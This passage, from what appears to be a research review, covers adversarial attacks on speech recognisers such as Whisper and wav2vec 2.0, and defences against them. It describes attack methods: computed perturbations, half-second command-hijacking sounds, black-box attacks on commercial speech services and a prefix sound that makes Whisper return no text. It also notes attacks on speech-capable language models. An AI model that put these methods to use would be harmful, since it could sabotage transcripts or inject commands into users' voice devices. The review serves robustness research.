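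The program computes this noise from only one to ten recordings, chosen for having a typical number of phonemes per second. It adjusts the noise to make the altered audio's transcript as different as possible from the original's. After each adjustment, it shifts the noise along the recording so that the noise has to work against many different speech sounds. The finished noise can be added to new recordings without further computation.

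On DeepSpeech2, the noise was 33 dB quieter than the speech but raised the character error rate from 0.07 to 0.83 and succeeded 87% of the time. Ordinary noise at the same level left the error rate at 0.07 and succeeded only 1% of the time. When the researchers played the noise and speech from separate tablets and recorded both with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 68% of 50 recordings.

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to features that phonemes share across recordings. But they do not report results by phoneme, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the noise affected vowels more than consonants. Shifting the noise during training raised the success rate from 39% to 87% when the recordings were also selected by phoneme density. The shifting may simply have prevented the noise from depending on its exact alignment with the speech. The noise succeeded much less often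 on recognisers it was not optimised for, with rates of 9% on Wav2Vec and 31% on SEW, another model that learns from raw audio.

An attacker can also try to change a single phoneme in the transcript. Markert and colleagues tried this on English and German versions of DeepSpeech, for example to turn "can" into "con" or the German "Frau" (woman) into "frei" (free). They used Carlini and Wagner's method, which can alter the whole recording even when only one sound in the transcript has to change.

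English seemed to require less work, possibly because its spelling follows its pronunciation less closely. But the researchers had only seven examples of each of three phoneme types in each language, which they considered too few for statistical tests. In most of their larger comparisons with the same attack, which involved longer, shorter or entirely different texts, the German version was easier to fool.

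Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings from 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as 16 chosen phrases. They report that the alterations were associated with consonant substitutions and vowel centralisation, in which vowels drift towards the neutral sound at the start of "about". They give no formant measurements or counts of substituted consonants. Their numerical results concern whether speaker-identification software still recognised the voice.

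The identification models recognised every speaker for the phrases "yes" and "open the door". For a long sentence about a wizard and a frog, one model recognised 44% of speakers and another recognised 72%. Dar and colleagues conclude that speakers were recognised more often for phrases rich in vowels than for those with many fricatives. Length seems to explain more of the difference, since the models also recognised at least 99% of speakers for the short phrase "shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of fricatives.

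This result is consistent with the finding that vowels are vulnerable to Kenansville. Abdullah and colleagues classified the sounds they altered in the original speech, while Dar and colleagues classified the sounds in the text they wanted DeepSpeech to produce. An attack with a vowel-rich target may have to alter many consonants in the recording, and the reverse is equally possible.

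## Why do simple local changes often fail against modern recognisers?

Kenansville fooled every recogniser that Abdullah and colleagues tested it on, but it did much less harm when other researchers ran it on newer ones. The later tests altered whole recordings rather than placing spikes in single phonemes, so their results apply to spikes only by analogy. They still show how well newer recognisers withstand changes made by a fixed rule, and they allow a rough check of the usual explanations.

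### The older attacks on newer recognisers

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran several published attacks against seven recognisers without separate language models, using clean test recordings from LibriSpeech. One of the attacks, Kenansville, hardly raised the word error rate while the signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 20 dB. Olivier and Raj treat that level as roughly the limit of noise that does not disturb a listener. At lower ratios, people could easily hear the damage.

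Olivier and Raj also tried the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues had used to turn one command word into another, but they counted any wrong text as a success to give the attack some chance on whole sentences. The table shows word error rates for this attack and for a perturbation they computed on a different network, the basic version of wav2vec 2.0. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

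| Recogniser | Clean audio | Genetic attack, 20 dB | Perturbation computed on basic wav2vec 2.0, 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention decoder | 5.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Transformer, attention decoder | 4.1% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 20.6% | 12.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.3% | 13.2% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 16.6% | 96.4% |
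| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |

Olivier and Raj report that the genetic attack does 8 to 20 percentage points of damage, although their figures give only 7 for one recogniser. They ran this attack on 100 recordings, so small differences between recognisers may be due to chance. They were not surprised by the modest result, because the original test used single command words, which are a far easier target.

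They were less sure why Kenansville had looked so much stronger in 2019. The original study used different recordings and a different measure of distortion, so the results are hard to compare. Abdullah and colleagues' published examples also sounded worse than LibriSpeech before any alteration, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise.

The measure of distortion could explain a good deal. Abdullah and colleagues used the mean squared error, the average squared change per sample, and their charts run from 0 to about 0.0175. Suppose a recording peaks at 1 and has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.2, the same proportion as the vowel in the spike example. An SNR of 20 dB then corresponds to an error of

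0.2² / 100 = 0.0004

which is at the far left of those charts. The SSA version of the attack made every recogniser fail on at least half of the words by an error of 0.01, or about 6 dB. If these assumptions are roughly right, most of the original successes came at SNRs that Olivier and Raj would consider plainly audible. The two teams disagree about how such audio sounds, since Abdullah and colleagues heard no drop in quality at 0.01.

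Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, tested Kenansville at three strengths while developing a detector for attacks. They removed the weakest frequency components of each recording, up to about 0.3%, 3% or 10% of its power (SNRs of about 25, 15 and 10 dB). The table gives word error rates for 100 recordings per recogniser. The last column gives results for projected gradient descent (PGD), an optimised attack on the whole recording.

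| Recogniser | Clean audio | Kenansville, 25 dB | Kenansville, 15 dB | Kenansville, 10 dB | PGD, 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LSTM | 5% | 7% | 21% | 50% | 95% |
| English, LSTM with language model | 4% | 5% | 20% | 49% | 100% |
| English, transformer with language model | 3% | 4% | 14% | 41% | 102% |
| German, wav2vec 2.0 | 9% | 11% | 27% | 49% | 102% |
| Mandarin, wav2vec 2.0 with language model | 4% | 5% | 22% | 62% | 90% |
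| Mandarin, transformer | 5% | 8% | 44% | 74% | 126% |
| Italian, LSTM | 16% | 21% | 46% | 73% | 121% |

Pizarro and colleagues consider only the harshest setting a threat. The 2019 study counts a sentence as a failure if even one word is wrong, and by that rule the middle setting, 15 dB, also does considerable damage. At that level, between 46% and 65% of the English sentences contained an error, compared with 20% to 31% of the clean ones. At the mildest setting, 25 dB, the range was 24% to 42%, so it had little effect by either rule.

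### Why a computed change of the same size succeeds

PGD looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where f is the recogniser, y the correct text, ℓ the penalty for wrong output and ε the size limit. The program takes a step along the gradient, scales the perturbation back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats.

At an SNR of 25 dB, the changes made by PGD and Kenansville are about equally loud. Their SNRs also agree to within 1 dB when averaged over short segments of the recording. Yet the English transformer had a word error rate of 102% under PGD and 4% under Kenansville. These recognisers are therefore robust to most changes of this size, but not all.

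A rough calculation shows why harmful changes are rare. By the earlier approximation for small changes, a perturbation δ changes the penalty by g · δ, where g is the gradient. The worst perturbation of size ε points along the gradient and raises the penalty by ε‖g‖. A perturbation in a random direction typically changes it by only ε‖g‖/√m, where m is the number of samples altered, because the effects of altering individual samples mostly cancel.

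| Samples altered | Advantage of the best direction over a random one | In decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (1% of a 31 ms phoneme) | 2.2 times | 7 dB |
| 496 (the whole phoneme) | 22 times | 27 dB |
| 48,000 (a three-second recording) | 219 times | 47 dB |

An attacker who can alter the whole recording therefore gains a great deal by computing the changes. With only five samples, choosing their values helps much less, and choosing which five to alter matters more. The approximation does not hold for spikes as high as the loudest sample in the file, because these are large changes, but it suggests that crude and computed perturbations should differ less when both are very short.

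### Training on damaged speech

Developers often add noise to training recordings and keep the transcripts unchanged. Training then minimises

E[ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

where E is the average over recordings and over noise δ drawn from the developers' collection. Any feature that noise often disturbs raises this average, so the network learns to rely on others. Hiss, clicks or crackle from an attacker's fixed rule may resemble noise that the recogniser has already met. PGD searches for the worst δ instead of drawing one at random, and training on the average case gives little protection against that.

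The comparison between Google's two models supports this explanation. Using the distortion-based method described earlier, Abdullah and colleagues estimated that only 13% of the words altered to fool the Normal model would fool the Phone model, compared with 78% in the other direction. They regard the Phone model's training on noisy calls as a rudimentary form of adversarial training. But Google does not disclose how else the two models differ.

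Their adversarial training of small keyword recognisers is a cleaner test because only the training data changed. It made the recognisers less sensitive to Kenansville, but accuracy on clean speech fell from 85% to 79% with the mildest version and to 38% with the harshest. Training on a particular kind of damage can therefore help against it, but it lowers accuracy on clean speech. That loss may be smaller for larger networks or better training settings.

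Modern design alone does not guarantee robustness. Sphinx, an older recogniser built mostly on statistical methods that predate deep learning, withstood both versions of the Kenansville attack better than DeepSpeech-1. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that DeepSpeech-1 had learned certain words or phrases too rigidly from publicly available data.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared many newer recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, including background noise at SNRs of 10 to 40 dB, echo, filtering and changes of speed. Its main score is the rise in word error rate, weighted so that errors count more when the sound is less degraded. Lower scores are better, and they are not in percentage points.

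| Recogniser | Background noise | White noise | Average over all ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.1 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Whisper medium | 2.8 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Whisper base | 8.7 | 9.6 | 33.6 |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters, transducer | 4.2 | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters, CTC | 4.2 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 4.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 15.5 | 16.2 | 33.5 |
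| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 13.1 | 17.6 | 33.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 26.0 | 42.4 |

Larger models were more robust within the Whisper family, whose members have similar designs and training data. White noise harmed the base version about three times as much as the large one. Larger versions of Parakeet (a recogniser from Nvidia) and wav2vec 2.0 were also more robust, but larger versions of HuBERT were not. Across all the recognisers, the number of hours of training speech made only a minor difference.

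The variety of the training speech may matter more. According to Shah and colleagues, Whisper coped best overall even though its developers did not add noise to its training recordings. The researchers infer that the recordings themselves probably included music, film soundtracks and many acoustic settings. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no access to the training data.

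Good results on one set of recordings don't guarantee robustness either. Canary, also from Nvidia, led a public ranking of recognisers but came fifth in this benchmark, mainly because it handled echo and changes of speed and pitch poorly. The order also changes for perturbations computed separately for each recording, where wav2vec 2.0 large did better than Whisper.

Noise training is the best-supported explanation, although its benefit should depend on the noise. Shah and colleagues note that it works best when developers know what kind of noise to expect and can collect examples. Both conditions hold for clicks on a phone line, but none of these studies compared recognisers trained with and without clicks.

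### Training with parts of the speech hidden

SpecAugment, a common training method, alters the features instead of the sound wave. It blanks a random block of adjacent frames or frequency bands and keeps the original transcript. Blanking eight frames, about 80 ms, may remove an entire phoneme, so the network has to learn to produce the transcript from what remains. Blanking frequency bands similarly discourages the network from depending on any one part of the spectrum.

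This resembles some simple perturbations more than others. Deleting a piece of audio is close to blanking a block of frames, and Kenansville's removal of weak components is a little like blanking frequency bands. A single spike instead adds energy, most noticeably at high frequencies. A network that has learned to do without those frequencies may ignore the extra energy, but it may also misclassify it as a speech sound.

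There is little direct evidence that blanking out parts of the training audio helps. Whisper's results are consistent with a benefit, since SpecAugment is the only such method that Shah and colleagues report its developers using. Pizarro and colleagues also trained their recognisers on audio with noise, missing stretches and missing frequency bands, but the strongest version of Kenansville still caused word error rates of 41% to 74%. Neither study trained the same recogniser with and without the blanking, so neither can show how much it contributed.

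Masked pretraining takes the idea further. Before training wav2vec 2.0 on any transcripts, its developers hide stretches of the network's internal representation of speech and train it to identify the hidden content from the rest. This should teach the network which sounds can fill a gap. It may help explain why a network with this kind of pretraining came closest to human listeners in Adolfi and colleagues' experiments on interrupted speech.

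The genetic attack also raised word error rates less for the three wav2vec 2.0 recognisers (7 to 13 points) than for the other four (15 to 20 points). But in the tests by Shah and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which has similar pretraining, coped poorly with ordinary noise despite 60,000 hours of pretraining speech. One possible reason is that this pretraining hides stretches of speech, which leaves nothing misleading in the gaps, whereas noise adds misleading sound. If so, masked pretraining should protect better against deletions than against spikes.

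Pretraining also creates a weakness, because many recognisers can share one publicly available network. Without using a transcript, Olivier and Raj computed perturbations that pushed the basic wav2vec 2.0 network's internal representation of the altered audio as far as possible from its representation of the original. At 20 dB, these perturbations produced word error rates of 82% and 96% in the two recognisers built on that network. The transformers and the larger wav2vec 2.0 model stayed at 13% or below, so a perturbation computed on a different network affected them little more than a crude one might.

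Even targeted perturbations made for one wav2vec 2.0 recogniser partly worked on the others. Olivier and Raj believe this was the first such result in speech recognition, and because of it they warn against building private recognisers on public pretrained networks.

### When can context restore a damaged sound?

How well context repairs a damaged sound depends on the word. Suppose the "t" at the start of a word favours the correct word by 99 to 1, and a perturbation damages it so that it favours a wrong word by 60 to 40. The table applies the calculation from the "pour tea" example to three sentences, again with invented numbers.

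| Spoken sentence | Wrong candidate | Context, correct to wrong | Probability of the correct word, undamaged | Probability of the correct word, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog wagged its tail" | pail | 98 to 2 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| "Please call Tim" | Kim | 50 to 50 | 99% | 40% |
| "Please call Mr Tarker" | Parker | 2 to 98 | 67% | 1% |

In the first sentence, the sound would have to favour "pail" by more than 49 to 1 before the recogniser made a mistake. In the second, both names fit equally well, so the recogniser makes a mistake if the sound even slightly favours the wrong one. A digit in a phone number is much the same, because the other digits rarely help to predict it. In the third, context favours the common name, so even mild damage to the sound would be enough to make the recogniser choose it over the rare one.

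An attacker who wants to cause any word error would therefore have more success damaging names, numbers and unusual words, which often matter most in a transcript. Similarly, an average error rate over all phonemes, like the 10% for spikes, probably combines many phonemes that context protects with a few that it does not.

The decoder's contribution is less clear. Olivier and Raj's study allows a fairly direct test because it includes LSTM and transformer encoders (the parts that process the audio), each with both CTC and an attention decoder, which learns likely word sequences. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 at 20 dB raised the transformer's word error rate by 7 points with CTC and 4 with the attention decoder. The attention decoder did not help the LSTM, whose error rate rose by 17 points with CTC and 18 with the decoder.

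The two Parakeet recognisers in the table differ in a similar way. The transducer version uses the text it has already produced to choose what comes next, while the CTC version does not. The transducer scored better in white noise (1.6 against 3.2), the same in background noise, and only slightly better on average. This kind of decoding therefore seems to help in some cases, but it can't be the main reason large recognisers cope with noise.

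A separate language model also seems to help only while the damage is limited. Background noise and room echo raised the word error rate of Pizarro and colleagues' English LSTM by 3.1 points without a language model and by 1.5 points with one. Under the strongest version of Kenansville, the recognisers with and without a language model both got about half the words wrong. With so many words damaged, the language model has little reliable context. The two recognisers also split words into different sets of pieces, which may explain part of the difference between their results under noise and echo.

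Besides words, the network can use the sound on either side of the damage. The layer measurements on DeepSpeech-2 do not show whether it does. The relative effect of a perturbation shrank in the recurrent layers, but Abdullah and colleagues had altered the whole of each isolated word, leaving no intact speech for the network to use. The recurrent layers may have averaged out changes that varied from one time step to the next, or they may respond less to changes of any kind. Repeating the measurement with one damaged phoneme in an otherwise intact sentence would test the role of context much better.

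## Which short changes still defeat modern recognisers?

Sounds of about half a second can defeat systems that choose from a short list of commands, and can make Whisper stop before it has transcribed anything. Whisper transcribes speech well in ordinary noise, but very faint noise computed to cause errors, added across the whole recording, still makes it get a third or more of the words wrong.

### Random damage and the worst possible damage

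Average-case robustness is how well a recogniser handles random damage, such as hiss or street noise. Worst-case robustness is how well it handles the most harmful perturbation of a given size. If one in a million perturbations of a certain loudness makes a recogniser fail, a test with a thousand random perturbations would almost certainly find no failures, but an attacker who can compute a harmful one would succeed every time.

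Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, measured both kinds on Whisper. They had full access to the models and used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each of 75 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they attacked a SpeechBrain transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual Whisper models.

| Recogniser | Parameters | Clean audio | White noise, 0 dB | Computed noise, 40 dB |
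|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |

The white noise at 0 dB has as much energy as the speech. The computed noise at 40 dB has one ten-thousandth of that energy, yet it causes more errors than the white noise in all five multilingual models and in two of the four English-only ones. This is consistent with the earlier rough calculation, in which an attacker who chose the best direction gained up to 47 dB over random noise in a three-second recording.

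Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise (52% against 89%) but about as many under the computed perturbation. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training made it more robust to random noise but not to attacks. They report that word error rate rose by 35 to 89 percentage points at 40 dB across all the Whisper models, although their detailed results give 32.5 to 90.3.

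The larger models did better under attack, but the true worst-case error rates may be higher than these figures. When the researchers limited the largest change to any sample instead of the total energy, Whisper large got 39% of words wrong at a reported average SNR of 49 dB. A perturbation that quiet also satisfies the 40 dB limit, so the first search probably missed the most harmful one.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper return one fixed sentence chosen by the attacker. They succeeded on between 53% and 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the model. The larger multilingual models required louder perturbations, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB for the largest.

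All of these perturbations can alter every sample. They show how quiet an attack on Whisper can be, but not how brief.

### Half a second against a spoken command

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech can't know what the person will say or exactly when. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, presented a half-second sound in 2020 that works at any moment of the speech. In simplified form, their program looks for the sound δ that minimises

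E[ℓ(f(x + shift(δ, τ)), t)]

where shift(δ, τ) starts the sound τ seconds into the recording, t is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many recordings x and starting times τ. A sound that depended on one particular word or moment would score badly on this average.

The researchers had full access to the two classifiers they targeted. One identified which of ten command words was spoken in a one-second clip, so the sound covered half of each clip. The other identified which of ten people was speaking in a 1.75-second clip, so the sound covered 29%. When the researchers added the sound to the audio files, both classifiers gave the researchers' chosen label about 97% of the time.

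The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker. In an office and a flat, the average success rate was 90% for commands and 89% for speakers. In a moving car, the rates fell to 78% and 74%, with 50 recordings for each. When four people spoke commands aloud with the sound playing nearby, the attack failed in only three of 240 attempts.

People could hear the sound, so Li and colleagues disguised it as birdsong, which could pass for a phone notification. Indoors, they played it at 50 to 55 dB of sound pressure, compared with about 60 dB for the speech. The paper's SNR figures measure the sound against the original birdsong, not the speech, so they can't be compared with the 40 dB in the Whisper study.

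Li and colleagues also varied the length from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The success rate exceeded 90% once the sound was longer than 0.2 seconds, or a fifth of a command clip. Both models combine information from the whole clip before they choose a label, which helps explain why a short sound can be enough. If a model simply averaged the evidence over time, and the sound replaced the evidence in a share q of the clip, then each moment of the sound would have to provide more than

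(1 − q) / q

times as much evidence as each moment of the speech. At half of the clip, the two need only be equal. At a fifth, the sound must be four times as persuasive, and at 1% it must be 99 times as persuasive.

Li and colleagues also tested short perturbations on DeepSpeech, which transcribes whole sentences. They turned "kitchen lights off" into "unlock the door" by altering only the stretch with the word "kitchen". But the effect usually faded after two or three words, and "turn down the heat and start the music" needed two separate perturbations to produce the same command. They report no success rate for these demonstrations on individual sentences.

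### Attacking commercial services with brief phonemes

*PhantomSound* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no access to the recogniser's internals, only the text that a commercial service returns. The attacker records a person's command, computes a perturbation by querying the service, and plays it through a hidden loudspeaker when the person next gives that command.

The researchers tested the attack on the speech services of Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, and over the air on five voice-controlled devices. It needed about 300 queries, or five minutes, to cause an incorrect transcription of any kind, and about 1,500 queries, or 25 minutes, to produce one the attacker chose.

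Attacks that rely only on a system's final answer usually blend two inputs and look for the point where the answer changes. This works for images because an image classifier always returns a label. But when Guo and colleagues blended "stop" with "backward", Google's service returned no text. They use phonemes to guide their search through similar-sounding phrases, such as "stop what" and "stalk what", for which the service still returns text.

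Guo and colleagues describe the injected phonemes as lasting a split second. Their example commands, such as "open", "on" and "down", are also very short, so even a brief sound can cover a large share of a command. The paper's success rate of over 95% is for getting past three systems that check whether a live person is speaking, not for causing wrong transcriptions. The person's real voice reaches the microphone at the same time, which helps the attack pass those checks.

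### A sound before the speech

Raina and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can stop Whisper from transcribing a recording without altering any of the speech. They used full access to the model to compute a 0.64-second sound, which they added to the beginning of each recording. Whisper then returned no text for more than 97% of the recordings. The same sound worked for different speakers and sentences. It makes a ten-second recording about 6% longer.

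The attack exploits Whisper's special tokens, which are vocabulary items that control the output instead of representing words. One of them marks the end of the text, and the decoder stops when it selects that token. An attacker can therefore produce an empty transcript by changing only the decoder's first choice, whereas garbling a ten-word sentence completely requires making Whisper mistranscribe ten clearly audible words.

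Attention allows a sound at the beginning to affect that choice. For each token, the decoder gives every position i in the encoded audio a weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant that position appears to be. A sound of 0.64 seconds takes up about 64 of Whisper's 3,000 frames, and silence fills any that the recording leaves unused. If all frames had the same score, the sound would receive 2% of the weight. If its frames scored 5 higher than the others, it would receive 76%. Whisper has many layers of attention and calculates these weights separately in each, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a sound's influence need not be proportional to its length. The encoder also uses attention, so the sound can change how it represents the speech that follows.

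A CTC recogniser has no end marker, so the same sound would have to make it output a blank at every later time step.

Other tokens specify the language of the speech and whether Whisper should transcribe or translate it. *Hearing the Unspoken* cites a related attack from 2024 that makes Whisper translate speech instead of transcribing it. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper's language detection with perturbations 45 dB quieter than the speech. When Whisper medium mistook Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, its word error rate rose above 100%. A single perturbation reused for every recording raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points. It lasted 30 seconds, so it was not a short change, but it also damaged the whole transcript by changing one early prediction.

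In 2025, researchers extended attacks to speech-capable language models, again using a fixed opening sound. These models combine a speech encoder with a large language model and can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it, which gives an attacker more behaviours to manipulate. Some of the sounds are meant to work only when the speech that follows is in a particular language. Like the attack on Whisper, these attacks are local because they leave the speech itself intact.

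### Three seconds of a live sentence

*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) attacks live speech by altering a single three-second stretch. The program transcribes the beginning of a sentence and uses a language model to predict the next words. A second network then uses the sound and the text to generate a perturbation 20 dB quieter than the speech in that stretch.

The attack targeted a large version of wav2vec 2.0 that had a word error rate of about 2% on clean speech. The most effective version of the attack raised that rate to 35.6%. White noise of the same length and loudness changed the clean-speech rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

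That result assumes that the program can play the perturbation immediately, although generating one took 0.6 seconds on average. In tests with a delay of half a second or one second, the word error rate was between 11% and 21%. Including the text raised the error rate by an average of 12 points over a sound-only version when there was no delay, but by an average of only two to three points when there was one, so predicting words may help much less in practice than the best result suggests.

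It is also unclear why the text helps. Replacing the predicted words with the recogniser's transcript of the three-second stretch reduced the error rate from 35.6% to 23.5%, so the benefit does not seem to come from accurate predictions. PGD produced an error rate of only 17.0%, even though it had the complete recording. An attacker with the complete recording can produce any perturbation that the live attack can, so PGD had not found the most harmful one.

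Perturbations computed for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate to as much as 19%, but Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual 4%. The paper suggests three possible reasons: Whisper's decoder can use context to override damaged sound, its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech may have made it less sensitive to local distortions, and it receives log-mel features where the other two models receive raw samples. The researchers did not compute three-second perturbations for Whisper itself, and those might raise its error rate further.

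The table compares the short attacks whose length and success rate are both known. The attackers had full access to the target in every case.

| Attack | Target | Length | Share of the recording | Result | Over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ten command words | 0.5 s | 50% of a one-second clip | Chosen word in 97% of trials | 90% indoors |
| Li and colleagues | Ten speakers | 0.5 s | 29% of a 1.75-second clip | Chosen speaker in 97% of trials | 89% indoors |
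| Raina and colleagues | Whisper | 0.64 s | 6% of a ten-second recording, added before the speech | No text for over 97% of recordings | Digital result only |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | 3 s | 30% of a ten-second recording | Word error rate of up to 35.6% | Not tested |

Even the shortest of these sounds lasts as long as about six average phonemes, and the three-second perturbation lasts as long as 38. None of the results shows that altering a single phoneme reliably defeats a modern recogniser. The attack on Whisper comes closest to a small change with a large effect, but it works by adding a sound before the speech.

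### Rebuilding the whole recording

Adversarial training can make a recogniser resistant to a muting sound. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested this on Whisper small and compared several existing attacks with a new one that rebuilds the entire recording. The new attack converts the speech into another network's internal features, alters them, and turns them back into speech with a vocoder, a program that generates sound from such features.

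The researchers computed every attack on the ordinary version of Whisper small, then tested the resulting audio on four adversarially trained versions. The table gives word error rates for English.

| Attack | Ordinary Whisper small | Adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to work across models | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% |
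| Rebuilt recording | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% |

The muting sound was the most effective attack on the ordinary model and had almost no effect on the trained ones. But the experiment did not test whether an attacker with access to a trained model could compute a new sound that works against it. The low error rates for PGD have the same limitation.

The rebuilt recordings probably still caused errors because the defences prepared Whisper for noise added to a recording, while the vocoder produces something closer to a different pronunciation of the same speech. Rebuilding the sound without trying to cause errors gave a word error rate of only 6.6%, so rebuilding alone does not explain the failures. The altered recordings also caused errors in recognisers that were not used in the attack, with error rates of 53% for Whisper large and 42% for a version of wav2vec 2.0.

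Ten volunteers heard no difference between the original and altered versions in 86% of pairs, and their transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.5%. In a small test, the researchers played 100 sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. Speech recognition had a word error rate of 78% on the altered speech and 7% on the original.

The vocoder generates a new sound wave, so this attack changes practically every sample in the recording, including those in words that the recogniser still transcribes correctly.

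## Can local changes be detected or repaired before recognition?

Spikes are the easiest local changes to find and repair. People speak by moving muscles, so the loudness and spectrum of speech change slowly compared with a click, as Nongpiur points out. Software can therefore search for a spike's sudden jump, discard the damaged samples and estimate their original values from the neighbouring ones.

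### Repairing one spike and a whole phoneme

The table shows nine invented samples covering one cycle of a 2,000 Hz wave.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | −700 | −1,000 | −700 | 0 |
| One spike | 0 | 700 | 10,000 | 700 | 0 | −700 | −1,000 | −700 | 0 |
| Spike repaired | 0 | 700 | 933 | 700 | 0 | −700 | −1,000 | −700 | 0 |
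| Seven samples replaced | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Replacement "repaired" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring samples of the original differ by at most 700. The spike creates two jumps of 9,300 in opposite directions, about 13 times the median jump, so a simple threshold finds it. A smooth curve through the two nearest samples on each side then gives the estimate

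x̂(n) = [4x(n−1) + 4x(n+1) − x(n−2) − x(n+2)] / 6

which is 933 here. The error falls from 9,000 to 67, and it would be smaller still for a lower-frequency wave.

A median filter is cruder because it replaces every sample, damaged or not, with the median of a short window. The spike becomes 700, the median of 700, 10,000 and 700, but the undamaged sample 7 also changes, from −1,000 to −700. To remove a run of 13 adjacent spikes, about 1% of a typical phoneme, the window must contain at least 27 samples. That is more than three cycles of this wave, so the filter would flatten the wave too. It is better to find the spikes first and repair only those samples.

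When all seven middle samples have the same value, only the zero at each end provides information about the original sound. A straight line between the zeros gives silence, but any other sound that started and ended at zero would leave the same numbers, so no formula could recover the original from them.

More of the surrounding audio helps, up to a point. Autoregressive methods predict each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

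x(n) ≈ a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p)

The software estimates the weights from the sound around the gap and chooses the missing values that fit them best. According to *Robust Multi-Modal Speech In-Painting* (2024), this works only if the gap is so short that the character of the sound doesn't change within it. The older methods the paper reviews handle gaps of up to 50 ms. Thirteen adjacent spikes last 0.8 ms, far below that limit, but an average vowel lasts 86 ms and exceeds it.

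Gaps in speech are also hard to repair because a missing phoneme usually differs from the sounds on either side, so extending those sounds into the gap produces the wrong phoneme. *Audio inpainting of music by means of neural networks* (2018) describes methods that aim only for a plausible result. In speech, a plausible filler could produce a fluent but wrong word.

Software can detect a replaced phoneme even when it cannot restore the original sound. Hundreds of identical non-zero samples in a row are rare in ordinary audio, except where the equipment cuts off peaks that are too loud. A transcription service could mark the affected word as unreliable or ask the speaker to repeat it.

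### Finding spikes in real speech

Many repair methods skip detection. *A Fast Iterative Method for Removing Impulsive Noise from Sparse Signals* (2019) notes that recent work on audio clicks assumed the locations of the damaged samples were already known. Damaged samples are harder to find in a consonant such as "s" than in a vowel, because the consonant's sound wave itself jumps rapidly.

Nongpiur's method uses wavelets, which split the sound into several scales. The finest scales contain the high frequencies and show precisely when a click occurs. At each of the three finest scales, the program sets a threshold

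τ = k · median(|W|)

where W stands for the wavelet values in a surrounding window and k is a constant chosen by experiment. The window must be long compared with a click but short compared with a phoneme, so that a click barely affects the median. The program reduces any larger value to the threshold and keeps its sign. The next three scales locate clicks less precisely, so the program subtracts an amount based on the click's size at a finer scale.

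Nongpiur tested click removal on TIMIT speech mixed with the sound of rain hitting a moving car, and reported much weaker clicks with no audible side effects. But the paper gives no recogniser error rates. Abdullah and colleagues placed spikes in 1% of a phoneme. Repairing those spikes would probably remove most of the errors they caused, since nearly all the original samples remain, but this is an inference from the sound wave.

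### Training on artificial spikes

A recogniser could also learn to tolerate spikes. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, added artificial impulsive noise to up to 10% of the samples in their training recordings. Each selected sample x changed to

x · (1 + 2D)

where D is a random number between −1 and 1, usually close to zero. The average change was half the sample's own value. Quiet samples therefore stayed quiet, unlike the spikes in the phoneme experiment, which all reached the loudest value in the recording.

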